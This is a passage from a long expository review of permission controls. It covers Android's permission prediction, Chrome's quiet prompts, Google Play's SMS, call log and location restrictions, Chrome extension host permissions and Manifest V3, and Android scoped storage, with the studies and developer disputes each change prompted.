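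The improvement was smaller for identifying refusals, which matter most for privacy. Participants refused 24% of prompts, so a phone that approved everything would have matched about three-quarters of their answers. On a combined measure of how well each method identified refusals, where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.50 and ask on first use scored 0.45. Most of the classifier's mistakes gave apps data that the user would have refused to share.

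The false data kept apps running. The phones refused more than 2,000 requests per person per day, but for all except two participants, apps produced only about three permission errors a day.

When a classifier predicts people's choices, they no longer make most of the decisions themselves. The 2018 phones let users review and change the classifier's decisions on a screen, but users had to notice a mistake first. A classifier also learns from whatever answers people give, so it will reproduce careless approvals as faithfully as considered ones.

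### Chrome's quiet prompts

Google has used prediction on a much larger scale in Chrome, mostly for the less sensitive decision of whether a website may send notifications. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues found that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020 were about notifications, and that users granted only 10% of these on desktop computers and 21% on Android (*“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*).

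Chrome 80 introduced a quiet version of the prompt. On desktop computers, it was a crossed-out bell in the address bar that people could click or ignore. Chrome used it on the websites whose requests people granted least often, and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. In a test with more than 40 million users, it reduced unnecessary refusals and dismissals by up to 30%, while the share of requests granted fell by about 5% at most.

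The rule about websites affected only 1–3% of notification requests, and the rule about refusals applied to 14% of users. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes the neural network that replaced the rule about refusals. It runs on the user's device and also covers location requests. Its inputs include how often the user has recently granted, refused, dismissed or ignored prompts, and whether they clicked or typed on the page just before the request. Google tuned it so that users would not have granted at least 95% of the requests it quieted. It acts only for people who have seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days.

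In a sample of more than 20 million desktop requests from June 2023, Chrome considered 43% of notification prompts for quieting by this method and quieted 96% of those, or about 41% of the total. It quieted about 19% of location prompts. Harbach and colleagues also surveyed 13,100 users in 156 countries. Of these, 84% found quieting at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it.

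About half of the respondents (51%) had not noticed the quieted prompt. That was partly the aim, but people who miss a request cannot grant it, even if they would have wanted to. A mistake still does less harm than on the phones Wijesekera and colleagues tested, because Chrome's network can make a request less noticeable but never grants one. A wrong prediction may leave the user without a useful feature, but it does not expose their data. Users can also override the quieting by clicking one of Chrome's embedded buttons.

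According to Harbach (2024), Firefox lets a site request notifications only within five seconds of the user doing something on the page. This simpler rule needs no prediction.

### Comparing developers with their competitors

Users would also see fewer prompts if apps requested fewer permissions. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's attempt to encourage this. Google grouped apps on its store by function and looked for permissions that few similar apps requested. It notified developers in the Play Console, the website where they manage their apps. Of the apps concerned, 59% then dropped permissions.

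This method can catch unnecessary permissions that Stowaway missed because the app's code used them. For example, a battery monitor that reads the user's location stands out if its competitors do not. But the method misses the problem if every battery monitor collects location for advertisers, and an app with an unusual feature may get a notice for a permission it needs. The notices were only advice, so developers who profited from the extra data could ignore them.

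## 2018–2026: Google Play limits who may request messages, call logs and location

In October 2018 Google restricted which apps on Google Play could request access to text messages and call logs. Bankhead (2018) announced that only the app a user had chosen as the default for text messages could read them, and only the default phone app could read the call log. Developers of other apps had 90 days before enforcement began. Users still answered Android's permission prompt, but Google now decided which apps could show it.

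Someone who picks a default messaging app wants to send and receive messages with it, so the reason for the access is clear. Google's *Preview* of its 2026 policy says an app must be the default before it asks the user for permission to access messages, and must stop using that permission as soon as the user picks another default. Assistant apps can qualify in the same way. Other apps may not list these permissions in their manifests unless Google grants an exception.

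The policy also limits what developers do with the data after they get access. They may use messages and call logs only for the app's main features, and never for advertising. Android's permission checks cannot enforce these limits, and no other technical barrier does, so Google has to find out about a breach before it can act.

### How a developer gets approval

Other apps may get an exception for uses that Google lists, including backup, caller ID, spam blocking, automation, emergency alerts and sharing messages between devices. The app must need the permission for its core functionality, meaning the main purpose without which it would be "broken or rendered unusable", and must have no other way to provide that function. Google also lists uses it does not accept, such as call recorders, predictive keyboards, market research and apps that locate family members or devices.

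Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes the procedure:

1. The developer uploads the app to the Play Console. If its manifest contains a restricted permission that the developer has not yet declared, a declaration form appears.
2. The developer selects the app's core functionality from Google's list of supported uses.
3. The developer provides a video of the app and, if it requires an account, a login for the reviewers.
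4. Google's reviewers check whether the app needs the permission for that use. This can take several weeks, during which the new version stays unpublished.
5. If the reviewers approve, Google publishes the version. If they refuse, Google emails the developer the result.

If a developer removes the permission, Google normally publishes the app within several hours, which gives developers in a hurry a strong incentive to do without it. Developers who ignore a required declaration cannot publish any changes, even to the app's store page, and Google may remove the app.

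*Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019) lists five criteria for the reviews. Reviewers consider how much the feature benefits users, how important the permission is to the app, whether a narrower alternative exists and whether an average user would understand the need for full access. They also consider the risk from all apps with the same use, so Google can refuse a careful developer because of what others might do with the same access.

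### How far access fell

By mid-January 2019, tens of thousands of developers had submitted a form or a new version of their app. Google then began removing apps that still requested the permissions without a form, while developers who had submitted one had until 9 March to comply. A year later, Google (2020) reported that the number of apps accessing text messages and call logs had fallen by 98%.

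That is a much larger effect than researchers had found for milder measures, such as Google's advisory notices and the switch to runtime prompts. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that the threat of removal from the store changes developers' behavior more than advice or the chance that users will refuse a permission.

The 98% combines apps that had never needed the data, apps that found a substitute and apps that gave up a useful feature. Google added that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core functions, but apps that used the data had to meet that condition to stay in the store.

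Google's later totals are also hard to interpret. Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024) counts almost 200,000 app submissions that Google rejected or made developers correct because of sensitive permissions. Google reported preventing 1.3 million apps from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data in 2024, and over 255,000 in 2025. The drop could mean that developers requested less access or that Google counted differently. None of these totals separates spyware from legitimate apps with a permission they did not need.

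### Automation, anti-theft and call-screening apps

Tasker lets people automate their phones, for example by having the phone act when a text message arrives. Google refused its request for access to text messages and call logs. In the letter published in XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions*, the reviewer ruled that automation based on calls and messages was ineligible. Tasker's developer, João Dias, publicized the refusal. Google then added task automation to the exceptions and approved Tasker, though 9to5Google reported that some similar apps still lacked access. The developer wakdev removed several functions from its NFC Tools and Droid Automation apps, including sending text messages automatically.

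Owners of a lost phone could text commands to the anti-theft app Cerberus to lock the phone, wipe its storage or photograph whoever had it, even when the phone had no internet connection. Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019) quotes the developers' complaint that Google's refusal to allow the permissions "basically kills" this feature. The developers removed the permissions to stay in the store. Google's list of unacceptable uses still includes device locators and remote control of a phone.

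Some apps failed the core-functionality test even though Google allowed the kind of feature they offered. EasyJoin Pro let people send text messages from another device. XDA Developers quotes Google's reply that such companion features were allowed but unnecessary for this app's core functionality.

The test had more serious consequences for Ugly Mugs, an app that helps sex workers in Ireland and the UK screen calls and texts for dangerous clients. Hundreds used it every day, according to Android Authority's *Google’s new permissions policy could cripple popular sex workers’ safety app* (2019). Caller ID was an approved use, but Google decided that Ugly Mugs did not need it for its core functionality. The app faced removal in March unless its developers disabled the screening. Lucy Smyth, director of the company behind it, suspected that nobody had read the application. In response, Google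 pointed to Bankhead's statement that its teams carefully review each submission.

An app with several features can lose its users if one of them is removed. XDA Developers noted that developers could move such a feature into a separate app, where it would be the core functionality. That would take extra work with no guarantee of approval, and users would still be sharing the same data with the same developer.

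Google applied the test less strictly to some uses. It accepted phone-call verification, in which an app confirms a new user's number by finding a call in the log, although signing up is not an app's main purpose. Truecaller's *Google Play store app permissions declaration* suggests answers to Google's form for developers who use Truecaller's verification software. In July 2026 Google announced that it would end this exception on 27 January 2027, according to its *Policy Deadlines*.

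### Substitutes that need no permission

Many developers had been requesting full access for a small task, and Google directed them to narrower interfaces.

| Task | Substitute | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a phone number by text | SMS Retriever | The app verifies the user automatically, and the user does not have to type in the code |
| Send an invitation by text | SMS Intent | The app writes the message and opens it in the default messaging app |
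| Call a number | Dial Intent | The app opens the phone app with the number filled in, and the user starts the call |

The last two resemble the trusted controls that Felt and colleagues recommended in 2012, because the user completes the action in an app they already use for it. They do little for Tasker, which has to act without the user, or for Cerberus, whose user no longer has the phone. Felt and colleagues reserved approval at installation for such cases, but Google Play replaced it with a review of the developer's reasons.

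### Location in the background

Google next restricted apps' access to location while they run in the background. In *Safer and More Transparent Access to User Location*, Vitaldevara (2020) wrote that many apps that requested background location could have given users the same experience without it. In the announcement's examples, an emergency alert app would have a strong case for background access, as would a social network whose users choose to share their location continuously with friends. A store locator would not, because it can look up the location while the app is open.

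Google had planned to apply the rule to new apps in August 2020 and to existing ones in November. It later moved the deadlines to 18 January and 29 March 2021, as Vitaldevara explained in *Tips for getting your app approved for background location access* (2020).

During this period, Android also made background location access harder to grant. On Android 10, the permission dialog can include "Allow all the time", so one tap is enough. Android 11 removed that option from the dialog. According to Google's *Request background location*, an app that targets Android 11 or later should first explain why it needs the access and let the user decline. A user who agrees then has to select "Allow all the time" on a settings page. If the user has allowed only approximate location, background location is approximate too.

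An app does not always need the background location permission to keep accessing location after the user leaves the app. Google's *Understanding location in the background permissions* describes an exception for a foreground service, a task that continues after the user minimizes the app. The task must continue something the user started in the app and end as soon as it has served that purpose.

To get full background access to location, the developer submits a declaration and a video, preferably no longer than 30 seconds, that shows the feature and the prompt. The app must also display a disclosure containing the word "location" and a phrase such as "when the app is closed". Google enforces these details. In the forum thread *Missing information in prominent disclosure*, a developer whose app Google had removed over its disclosure asked what the dialog should look like.

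The form accepts only one feature, but approval covers the whole app. Google's example is a family app that uses background location both to alert parents when a child leaves an area and to advertise nearby offers. Google advises the developer to declare the safety alert, because reviewers give little weight to advertising. Google refuses apps that request location only for advertising, but an app with a good enough reason may also use the location for advertising if it tells users and follows Google's advertising rules. The policy would therefore stop a battery monitor that tracks people only for advertising, but a family app could justify its access by a child's safety and then use the location for advertising too.

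### More permissions under review

Google (2019) said it was preparing guidance for every runtime permission. By 2026 developers also had to justify requests for a user's whole photo library, all files on the phone, the list of installed apps and the ability to install other software.

Google Play will next limit access to contacts and precise location. From 27 January 2027, developers whose apps target Android 17 or later must explain why the contact picker or the location button is not enough before they can request broader access. Google originally set this date for 28 October 2026. Google says it will also require declarations for access to devices on the local network and for managing contacts in August 2027.

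### The accessibility service as a way around

Android's accessibility service helps people with disabilities use their phones by letting an app read what other apps show on the screen and press their buttons. An app with this access could read text messages as they appear, even without permission to read messages. Google cannot easily narrow the service, because people who depend on it need it to work in every app.

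Google Play restricts how developers may use Android's accessibility service. They must use a narrower permission where one would work, and they may not use the service to get around Android's privacy controls or to record calls. Google Play separately prohibits developers from obtaining message or call-log data by other methods. Apps not designed for people with disabilities may still use the service, but their developers must declare the use, explain it in the app and obtain the user's consent.

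Since 28 January 2026 the policy has explicitly barred apps from using the service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions", a description that fits AI agents. Google's *Preview* of the change presents it as a clarification of existing rules and warns that such apps could change settings or act without the user's knowledge. Android also has a narrower route, AppFunctions, through which developers can offer particular functions of their apps to agents. An agent can use it only in apps whose developers have adopted it.

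### Protection without attention, and its price

A store rule protects people who would have tapped "Allow" without thinking. It can also require apps to accommodate people who refuse, which a prompt cannot do. Google requires developers to make a reasonable effort at this, for example by letting users type in a phone number.

The limits do not apply to apps installed from outside Google Play, and they depend on reviewers recognizing false declarations. In *New Google Play policy cuts both ways*, Kaspersky expected honest developers to give up permissions they did not need, but saw the exceptions as a weakness.

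Reviewers also refuse access that they should grant. Google reversed its decision on Tasker after the developer published the refusal, but a developer with a smaller following might not have won a reversal. XDA Developers objected that Google's discretion over "core functionality" overrode informed users who wanted a feature and had paid for it.

Google also competes with some of the developers it judges. Bankhead wrote that Google applied the same criteria to dozens of its own apps. *Google’s change to SMS, calling permissions is still hobbling popular apps* (2019) observed that Cerberus could do more than Google's Find My Device, which had no text commands. The refusal removed that advantage, although there is no evidence that Google refused Cerberus for that reason. The accessibility rule raises the same concern, because Google makes an AI assistant and also decides how other companies'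 agents may operate an Android phone.

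## 2018–2026: browser extensions and access to every website

Many browser extensions need access as broad as what Android's accessibility service grants. A password manager has to recognize the login form on any site its user visits, a grammar checker has to read any text box the user types in, and an ad blocker has to act before a page finishes loading. Their developers therefore request a host permission for every website, and Chrome warns that the extension can "read and change all your data on all websites". The warning is accurate, but Chrome shows the same one for a careful password manager and for spyware.

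By October 2018 the Chrome Web Store had more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used extensions, according to the Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018). Google acknowledged in the post that host permissions had led to a lot of misuse, both malicious and unintentional, because they let extensions read and change pages automatically. It promised to give users more control over which sites an extension could reach and to introduce a new manifest format, Manifest V3, that would reduce the need for broad access.

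### Access after a click, or on named sites

Some extensions need access to a page only when the user clicks their icon. A hypothetical extension that saves recipes is one example. Chrome's activeTab permission is suited to such extensions. Google explains that access starts with the click and lasts while the user stays on the same site. Chrome shows no warning for activeTab at installation. An attacker who took over the recipe extension would have to wait for a click and would then get access to only that site.

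Developers decide whether to use activeTab, but since Chrome 70 users have been able to impose a similar limit themselves. Google's *User controls for host permissions* describes three settings:

- On click, the extension gets temporary access to a site when the user clicks its icon there.
- On specific sites, it runs automatically on the sites the user has chosen and needs a click everywhere else.
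- On all sites, it runs automatically wherever its manifest allows.

When an extension tries to run on a site it cannot access, Chrome puts a badge on the extension's icon. If the user then grants access, the page may have to reload, because some extensions need to insert their scripts before the page appears. If an extension tries to read another site's cookies in the background without access, the attempt fails and Chrome shows no badge, because no open page is involved. For such cases Google recommends optional permissions, which the developer lists separately in the manifest and the extension requests while it is in use. Chrome allows the request only in response to a user action, such as pressing a button.

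The 2018 controls made no difference to people who didn't change the settings, because extensions kept the access they already had. In 2020 Google's extensions team said a future version of Chrome would stop granting host permissions at installation by default. Vincent (2023) was still asking the team for news of that plan in May 2023, in *Default host permission grants during installation*.

Running extensions only on click also works poorly for those that most need broad access. A password manager limited this way cannot offer to fill in a form when the page opens, and an ad blocker would let advertisements load before the user clicked.

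### What Manifest V3 changed

Google said it introduced Manifest V3 to improve security, privacy and performance. Under Manifest V2, an extension could download JavaScript from a server after installation and run it, so Google's reviewers might never see the code that ran on people's computers. Manifest V3 extensions must include all their code in the package that Google reviews. Chrome also blocks functions such as eval, which run text as code. Google had already banned obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read, in 2018, when more than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained it.

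Manifest V3 also changed how extensions run in the background. Previously, an extension could keep a hidden page open for as long as the browser was running. Manifest V3 replaces this page with a service worker, a script that Chrome starts when there is an event for the extension to handle and stops after 30 seconds of inactivity. This saves memory and may leave malicious code less time to act. But the script loses whatever it held in memory each time it stops, so the developer has to save that information and reload it. EFF objected that service workers also lack the standard functions that websites and background pages can use.

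The most disputed change concerns how ad blockers filter a browser's requests. Under Manifest V2, when a news page tried to load a script from an advertising server, Chrome paused the request and passed its details to the ad blocker. The blocker's code compared the address with its filter lists, or ran any other test its developer had written, and then allowed, altered or cancelled the request.

Under Manifest V3, an ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance through an interface called declarativeNetRequest. One rule might block every request to an advertising server from other sites. When a news page requests a script from that server, Chrome finds the matching rule and blocks the request itself. The ad blocker doesn't have to run any code or access what the user is loading.

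Like a system picker, this arrangement lets the platform handle the sensitive data, so an ad blocker can do its basic job without access to any website. One example is uBlock Origin Lite, which the developer of the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin made for Manifest V3. Its Chrome Web Store listing describes it as "permission-less". The stronger filtering modes still need access to every site, but people can choose whether to grant it.

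### Objections and the end of Manifest V2

Ad-blocker developers objected that rules written in advance are less flexible than code and that Chrome limited how many rules they could use. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the limits as 30,000 rules for each extension and 330,000 for all extensions in a browser combined. EasyList, a filter list that many blockers start from, has more than twice as many rules as the per-extension limit allows. Developers also worried that several blockers would compete for the shared allowance, and that ads would briefly reappear while a service worker restarted.

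Google's advertising business made people suspicious of its motives. EFF's *Chrome Users Beware* (2021) pointed out that Google had trackers on 75% of the million most popular websites. EFF also doubted that Manifest V3, Google's new rules for Chrome extensions, would improve security much, because an extension could still watch requests even though it could no longer block them with its own code. It quoted the manager of Firefox's add-on operations, who had said in 2020 that people who make malicious add-ons mostly wanted data and could get it just by watching requests.

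Google made some concessions after talks with the developers. According to Google's *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3*, an extension could originally offer 50 filter lists and enable ten at once, and Google raised these limits. It also adjusted how long service workers could run.

The transition to Manifest V3 took much longer than Google had planned. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) reports that the original deadline was January 2023, but developers had moved less than 5% of extensions before Google paused the plan that year. It also reports that developers switched 3,128 extensions to Manifest V3 and then switched them back. By early 2024, however, nine in ten new uploads used Manifest V3.

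Google phased out Manifest V2 in stages, according to its *Manifest V2 support timeline*. The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022. In October 2024, Chrome began disabling installed ones for ordinary users, who could turn them back on until July 2025. Google deleted the remaining Manifest V2 extensions from the store on 31 August 2026.

uBlock Origin was one of the extensions deleted, and uBlock Origin's project page now tells people that it works best on Firefox, which still supports both versions. Brave, a browser built on the same code as Chrome, applies the community's filter lists itself, as *Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Microsoft began moving users of its Edge browser off Manifest V2 in August 2026, when 95% of the top extensions of that type in its store had already switched, according to Microsoft (2026).

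### Whether ad blockers got worse

To test how much the move from Manifest V2 to V3 reduced ad blocking, Lukic and Papadopoulos compared the V2 and V3 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock. The uBlock versions were uBlock Origin (V2) and uBlock Origin Lite (V3).

Ten copies of Chrome visited each website at the same time. One had no ad blocker, eight had one blocker each, and the last had all four Manifest V3 blockers. Each copy accepted the site's cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down, while other extensions counted the advertisements and recorded every request. The researchers matched those requests against a database of known trackers. They calculated the number blocked by subtracting each copy's count from the count for the copy without a blocker. They began in May 2025, repeated the procedure five times and got consistent results for 924 popular websites that carry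 advertising.

The Manifest V2 blockers stopped an average of 1.46 advertisements per site and the Manifest V3 blockers stopped 1.42, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Manifest V3 blockers stopped more trackers. The uBlock figures below are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Ad blocker | Trackers blocked per site, Manifest V2 | Trackers blocked per site, Manifest V3 |
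|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| AdGuard | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Stands | 11.3 | 16.5 |
| uBlock | 21 | 21 |
| Average | 14.5 | 16.3 |

The study shows that four developers could keep their extensions' default protection under the new restrictions. Because it compares finished products, Adblock Plus and Stands may have improved because their developers changed the filter lists during the rewrite, rather than because declared rules block trackers better than code does. Installing all four blockers together stopped as many trackers as uBlock Origin Lite alone, so the shared limit on rules did not visibly reduce protection.

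The result for advertisements is less precise than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from about 9% fewer advertisements blocked under Manifest V3 to about 4% more. The counts are also low, because the tool recorded only certain kinds of display advertisement and because sites tend to load fewer trackers and advertisements for European visitors, like those in this experiment.

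The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. They repeated the test on two smaller samples that included little-known sites and again found no loss. Early Manifest V3 versions of AdGuard and uBlock did as well as later ones. In Firefox, the two uBlock versions performed alike on 824 sites.

Two reviewers also compared screenshots of 100 page visits under each version. They found very few missed advertisements and no real difference in how often pages broke. But the Manifest V3 blockers left an empty box in place of an advertisement in 21% or 22% of cases, depending on the reviewer, while the older blockers never did.

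### What uBlock Origin's users lost

All of these tests used default settings and visited only home pages, so they could not detect the loss of features that people switch on themselves. uBlock Origin's advanced mode has a point-and-click firewall that lets users decide site by site what a page may load, but uBlock Origin Lite doesn't. Lukic and Papadopoulos also cite a complaint from uBlock Origin's developer that a rule could not depend on which top-level site the user was visiting. An expert might want such a rule to allow a video server on one site and block it everywhere else.

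Chrome also rejects some of the text patterns that uBlock Origin's filters use, so the developer had to leave those filters out. TinFoilHat (2025), a member of the Privacy Guides forum, summarized users' discussions of what was missing and added that filter lists updated only when the extension itself did. That matters when a website changes its advertising code to get around a filter. Manifest V3 doesn't require this, though, since Adblock Plus found a way to update its lists separately. Some other functions that users listed as missing, such as rewriting a page's content before it arrives, had only ever worked in Firefox.

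Most people who use an ad blocker keep its default settings, and Manifest V3 seems to have affected them little, apart from leaving some empty boxes on pages. It mainly hurt the minority who wrote their own rules or wanted more control.

### What the new rules did to malicious extensions

Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested the security benefit of Manifest V3 by converting 517 known malicious extensions to it from Manifest V2. More than two-thirds had collected user data, and others had replaced advertisements or changed browser settings. The researchers ran each converted extension in an automated browser and counted it as still harmful if it tried to contact an address on their lists of malicious, advertising and tracking servers.

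After the conversion, 154 of the 517 extensions (30%) were still harmful. The researchers then changed the manifests to make some of the extensions' own files available to web pages, which let the extensions bring in outside code again. This raised the number of harmful extensions to 290 (56%).

Both figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The researchers' converter could not handle extensions that relied heavily on background pages, including harmless ones, but an attacker could rewrite the code by hand, as the makers of ad blockers did. Manifest V3 made existing malicious extensions harder to reuse, but the most common kind of malicious extension mainly needs to read pages, which Manifest V3 still allows.

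Bringing all code into the package also helps only if reviewers catch the harmful code in it. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) covers 366,617 extensions downloaded from the Chrome Web Store between March 2020 and March 2024, along with the labels Google uses to record why it removed an item. By the end of that period, just over half were gone from the store. Google had removed 79% of those for breaking its rules, and developers had withdrawn the rest.

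Moreno and colleagues compared the extensions' code and behavior and found 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had removed. Among rule-breaking extensions, 86% were extremely similar to something Google had already examined, and removing them typically took months or years. Most of the rule-breakers were not spyware. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% replaced the new-tab page, and many broke rules against spam or duplicates.

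Google labelled 5,647 of the removed extensions as malware. Antivirus programs would have been little help against them. When the researchers looked them up on VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, 95% were not in its records and another 3% had never been flagged.

### When a trusted extension turns harmful

An extension can also be harmless when it passes review and become harmful later. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes several cases. A new owner of The Great Suspender, a popular extension, added malicious code in an update. In 2024, attackers used phishing emails to take over extension developers' accounts and publish harmful updates under their names. In December 2024, attackers compromised the extension of the security company Cyberhaven, which showed that software sold to businesses was also at risk.

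Permissions offer little protection when an extension is sold or stolen. Chromium checks updates only for added access, and an extension that can already read every website needs none to start copying passwords. The update installs automatically without notifying the user. Narrower permissions would limit what a new owner or thief could access, just as they limit the damage from a security bug.

Google also announced in 2018 that it would protect developers' accounts by making them use two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The 2024 emails worked despite that requirement.

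### AI assistants in the browser

Many more extensions now have a reason to request access to every page because they offer AI assistance. An extension that summarizes articles or drafts replies has to read what the user is reading, and it usually sends the text to a company's server, where the language model runs.

Seetharam and colleagues collected 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They looked for warning signs in each extension's manifest, code and network traffic, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found 154 malicious extensions (2.8% of the collection) that nobody had reported before, and may have missed others. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that AI extensions are more dangerous than others.

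They combined these with 187 malicious extensions from earlier reports. Of the total, 29 posed as generative AI tools, often under the names of products such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Some sent users' data to the attackers, and some redirected what people typed into the browser's search bar. Attackers also used declarativeNetRequest, which Google had introduced to keep network data away from extensions, because its rules can redirect requests as well as block them.

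A conversation with a chatbot is text on a web page, so any extension with access to all websites can read it, even one unrelated to AI, such as a coupon finder. People may tell a chatbot about their health or paste in a company's documents, and no separate permission protects that text.

### Why the permission looks the same for good and bad uses

Whether access to a page does harm depends on what the extension does with it.

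| Type of extension | What users want | Harmful use of the same access |
|---|---|---|
| Password manager | Reads the login form and fills it in | Copies the password |
| Grammar checker | Reads what the user types and suggests corrections | Stores private messages |
| Coupon finder | Adds a discount code to a shop's page | Changes links to earn a commission on the purchase |
| AI assistant | Sends the page to a server and shows a summary | Sends the page to a server and keeps or sells it |

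A reviewer who reads the code of the first three types has some chance of noticing the difference. The AI assistant's code on the user's computer can be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what the company does with the text after receiving it, which neither Chrome nor a reviewer can see. The extension doesn't need another permission to contact the server, because access to every website covers sending data as well as reading it.

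Ad blocking avoided this problem because developers could list most of the addresses to block in advance, and Chrome could do the blocking. Nobody can write a similar list for "summarize this page" or "improve this sentence", because the extension has to read the text. Requiring a click or a list of approved sites limits how many pages an assistant sees, but someone who clicks to have a medical report summarized still has to trust the company with the report.

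## 2019–2026: scoped storage and the apps it broke

Until 2019, Android's storage permission was about as broad as a browser extension's permission to access every website. Android phones have a shared area for photos, downloads and documents, called external storage because it was once on a removable card. *ScopeVerif* (Lei, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the old rules an app could access either all of this area or none of it. A photo editor that needed one picture could also read a bank statement in the downloads folder and the files that other apps kept in their own folders in the shared area.

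*Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found that about 60% of Android apps requested permission to write to this area. Apple had never allowed direct access to stored files, so iPhone apps used a system dialog instead.

Advertising code in some apps abused the access by using shared files to pass a user identifier from one app to another. Users could not reset this identifier, although they could reset Android's official advertising ID. Apps that left login credentials in the shared area exposed them to any app with the permission. The security company Check Point showed that a malicious app could replace another app's program files before that app installed them.

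The Android Open Source Project's *Scoped storage* gives Google's reasons for dividing storage access. Google wanted to protect photo metadata and downloaded documents, stop apps from changing or deleting people's files without explicit permission, and reduce the clutter that apps left behind.

### Four ways to reach a file

Scoped storage, which Google introduced with Android 10, replaced the single permission with several narrower kinds of access:

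- An app can use its own folder without any permission. Android deletes the folder when the user uninstalls the app.
- An app can add photos, videos and audio to shared collections without permission. It needs a permission to read media from other apps, and the user's consent to change or delete it.
- For other files, the app opens a system picker. The user chooses a file or a whole folder, and the app receives an address that works only for that choice.
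- A special all-files permission opens most of the shared area. The user has to switch it on in the settings, and Google Play requires developers to justify it.

The change affected three common types of app very differently.

| App | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photo editor | Storage permission, then any file | Permission to read media, or a photo picker; the user confirms changes to other apps' pictures |
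| File manager | The same permission, used to browse the whole shared area | Folders the user selects, or the all-files permission |
| Backup app | The same permission, used to copy the whole shared area, including other apps' folders | The all-files permission, which leaves out other apps' folders |

The photo editor loses almost nothing it needs, but Google recognized that the picker could serve the other two apps poorly. Google's *Manage all files on a storage device* notes that an antivirus app would have to keep asking its user to select folders, and that file managers and backup apps have similar needs.

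The new wording could confuse users too. According to Google's *Storage updates in Android 11*, an app that requests the older read permission shows a prompt about photos and media, but the settings page lists the app under "Allowed for all files".

### A retreat, then enforcement

Google announced the restrictions in March 2019 with the first test version of Android 10. CommonsWare's *The Death of External Storage* (2019), by the Android author Mark Murphy, concluded that external storage as developers knew it "effectively is dead". Murphy also complained that Google had done little in the previous two years to teach developers about the picker. Readers pointed him to one conference talk that spent about a minute on it.

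In April, Sharkey and Grubb (2019) replied for Google in *Android Q Scoped Storage* that apps following the company's existing advice should see "minimal impact". They accepted that some developers needed more time, so apps targeting Android 9 or earlier would keep the old access by default. By June, apps targeting Android 10 could keep it too if their developers added one setting to the manifest.

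Google still planned to impose scoped storage on every app in 2020, whatever Android version the app targeted, but it dropped that plan too. In Android 11, apps lost the opt-out only if they targeted the new version, a concession that Android Police (2020) attributed to the criticism from developers. Lei and colleagues report that Android 12 stopped honoring the opt-out altogether.

Android 11 also introduced the all-files permission, but developers could not request it on Google Play until 2021. Android Police (2021) pointed out that a file manager that targeted Android 11 in the meantime would have been useless. Google's review of these requests took effect in May 2021.

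### Software that opened files by path

Most software opens a file by its path, such as /sdcard/Music/song.mp3. Android 10 applied the new rules in MediaProvider, the system component that catalogues shared files. Requests by path bypassed MediaProvider, and intercepting them in the kernel would have taken Google considerable work. Apps under scoped storage therefore couldn't use paths for shared files. Their developers had to rewrite a lot of code, which was especially awkward for those using libraries written for other systems.

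Android 11 let apps open media files by path again. It used FUSE, which passes file operations from the kernel to an ordinary program, here MediaProvider. MediaProvider can allow the request, refuse it or remove sensitive details from the file. This made existing code work again but added steps to each operation.

Google and outside developers measured very different slowdowns. Google's figures come from its documentation, and the developers' from two reports on the Google Issue Tracker.

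| Who measured, and what | Result |
|---|---|
| Google: reading files from start to finish on a tuned Pixel 2, compared with the media interface | About the same |
| Google: random reads and writes on the same model | Up to twice as slow |
| Navigation app developer: a shared folder compared with the app's private storage | 10–15 times slower |
| Another developer: reading from an SD card on a Motorola phone, Android 11 compared with Android 10 | About 111 times slower |

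The last figure is calculated from the reported times of 61,674 and 6,861,407 nanoseconds. Reads from the Motorola's internal storage took the same time on both versions, so the phone as a whole had not slowed down. Each developer tested a setup that was causing trouble, so their figures don't represent Android phones in general. But Google's best result came from a phone it had tuned for FUSE.

Google told the navigation developer that it expected some slowdown because Android now intercepted every file operation, although Google's own tests had not shown such a large one. It suggested moving the data to the app's own folder, which bypasses FUSE. Another developer replied that this would not help an app that needed all the files on the device.

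Google later acknowledged in the Android Open Source Project's *FUSE passthrough* that the slowdown was especially visible on cheaper phones. In Android 12, MediaProvider can check access when an app opens a file, then let the kernel handle reads and writes directly. Phones upgraded from Android 11 cannot use this because they keep their old kernel.

The picker interface is also slow. A file manager that searches a large folder through it has to query the system about every file. Developers complained that this was 100 times slower than using paths. *Scoped Storage Stories* (2019) called that partly hyperbole but acknowledged that the slowdown was real. Hansson's *Optimize FileSystemProvider.includeFile* describes a change to Android that cut the slowest part of one such search from about 33 seconds to 22.

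The picker was missing on some phones. CommonsWare reported that manufacturers could remove or replace it, and that Google did not seem to test for this.

### Folders closed even to the picker

For apps that target Android 11 or later, the picker no longer grants access to the top level of the phone's storage or to the whole Download folder, so a file manager cannot use it to request everything in one step. The all-files permission restores this access but does not open other apps' folders.

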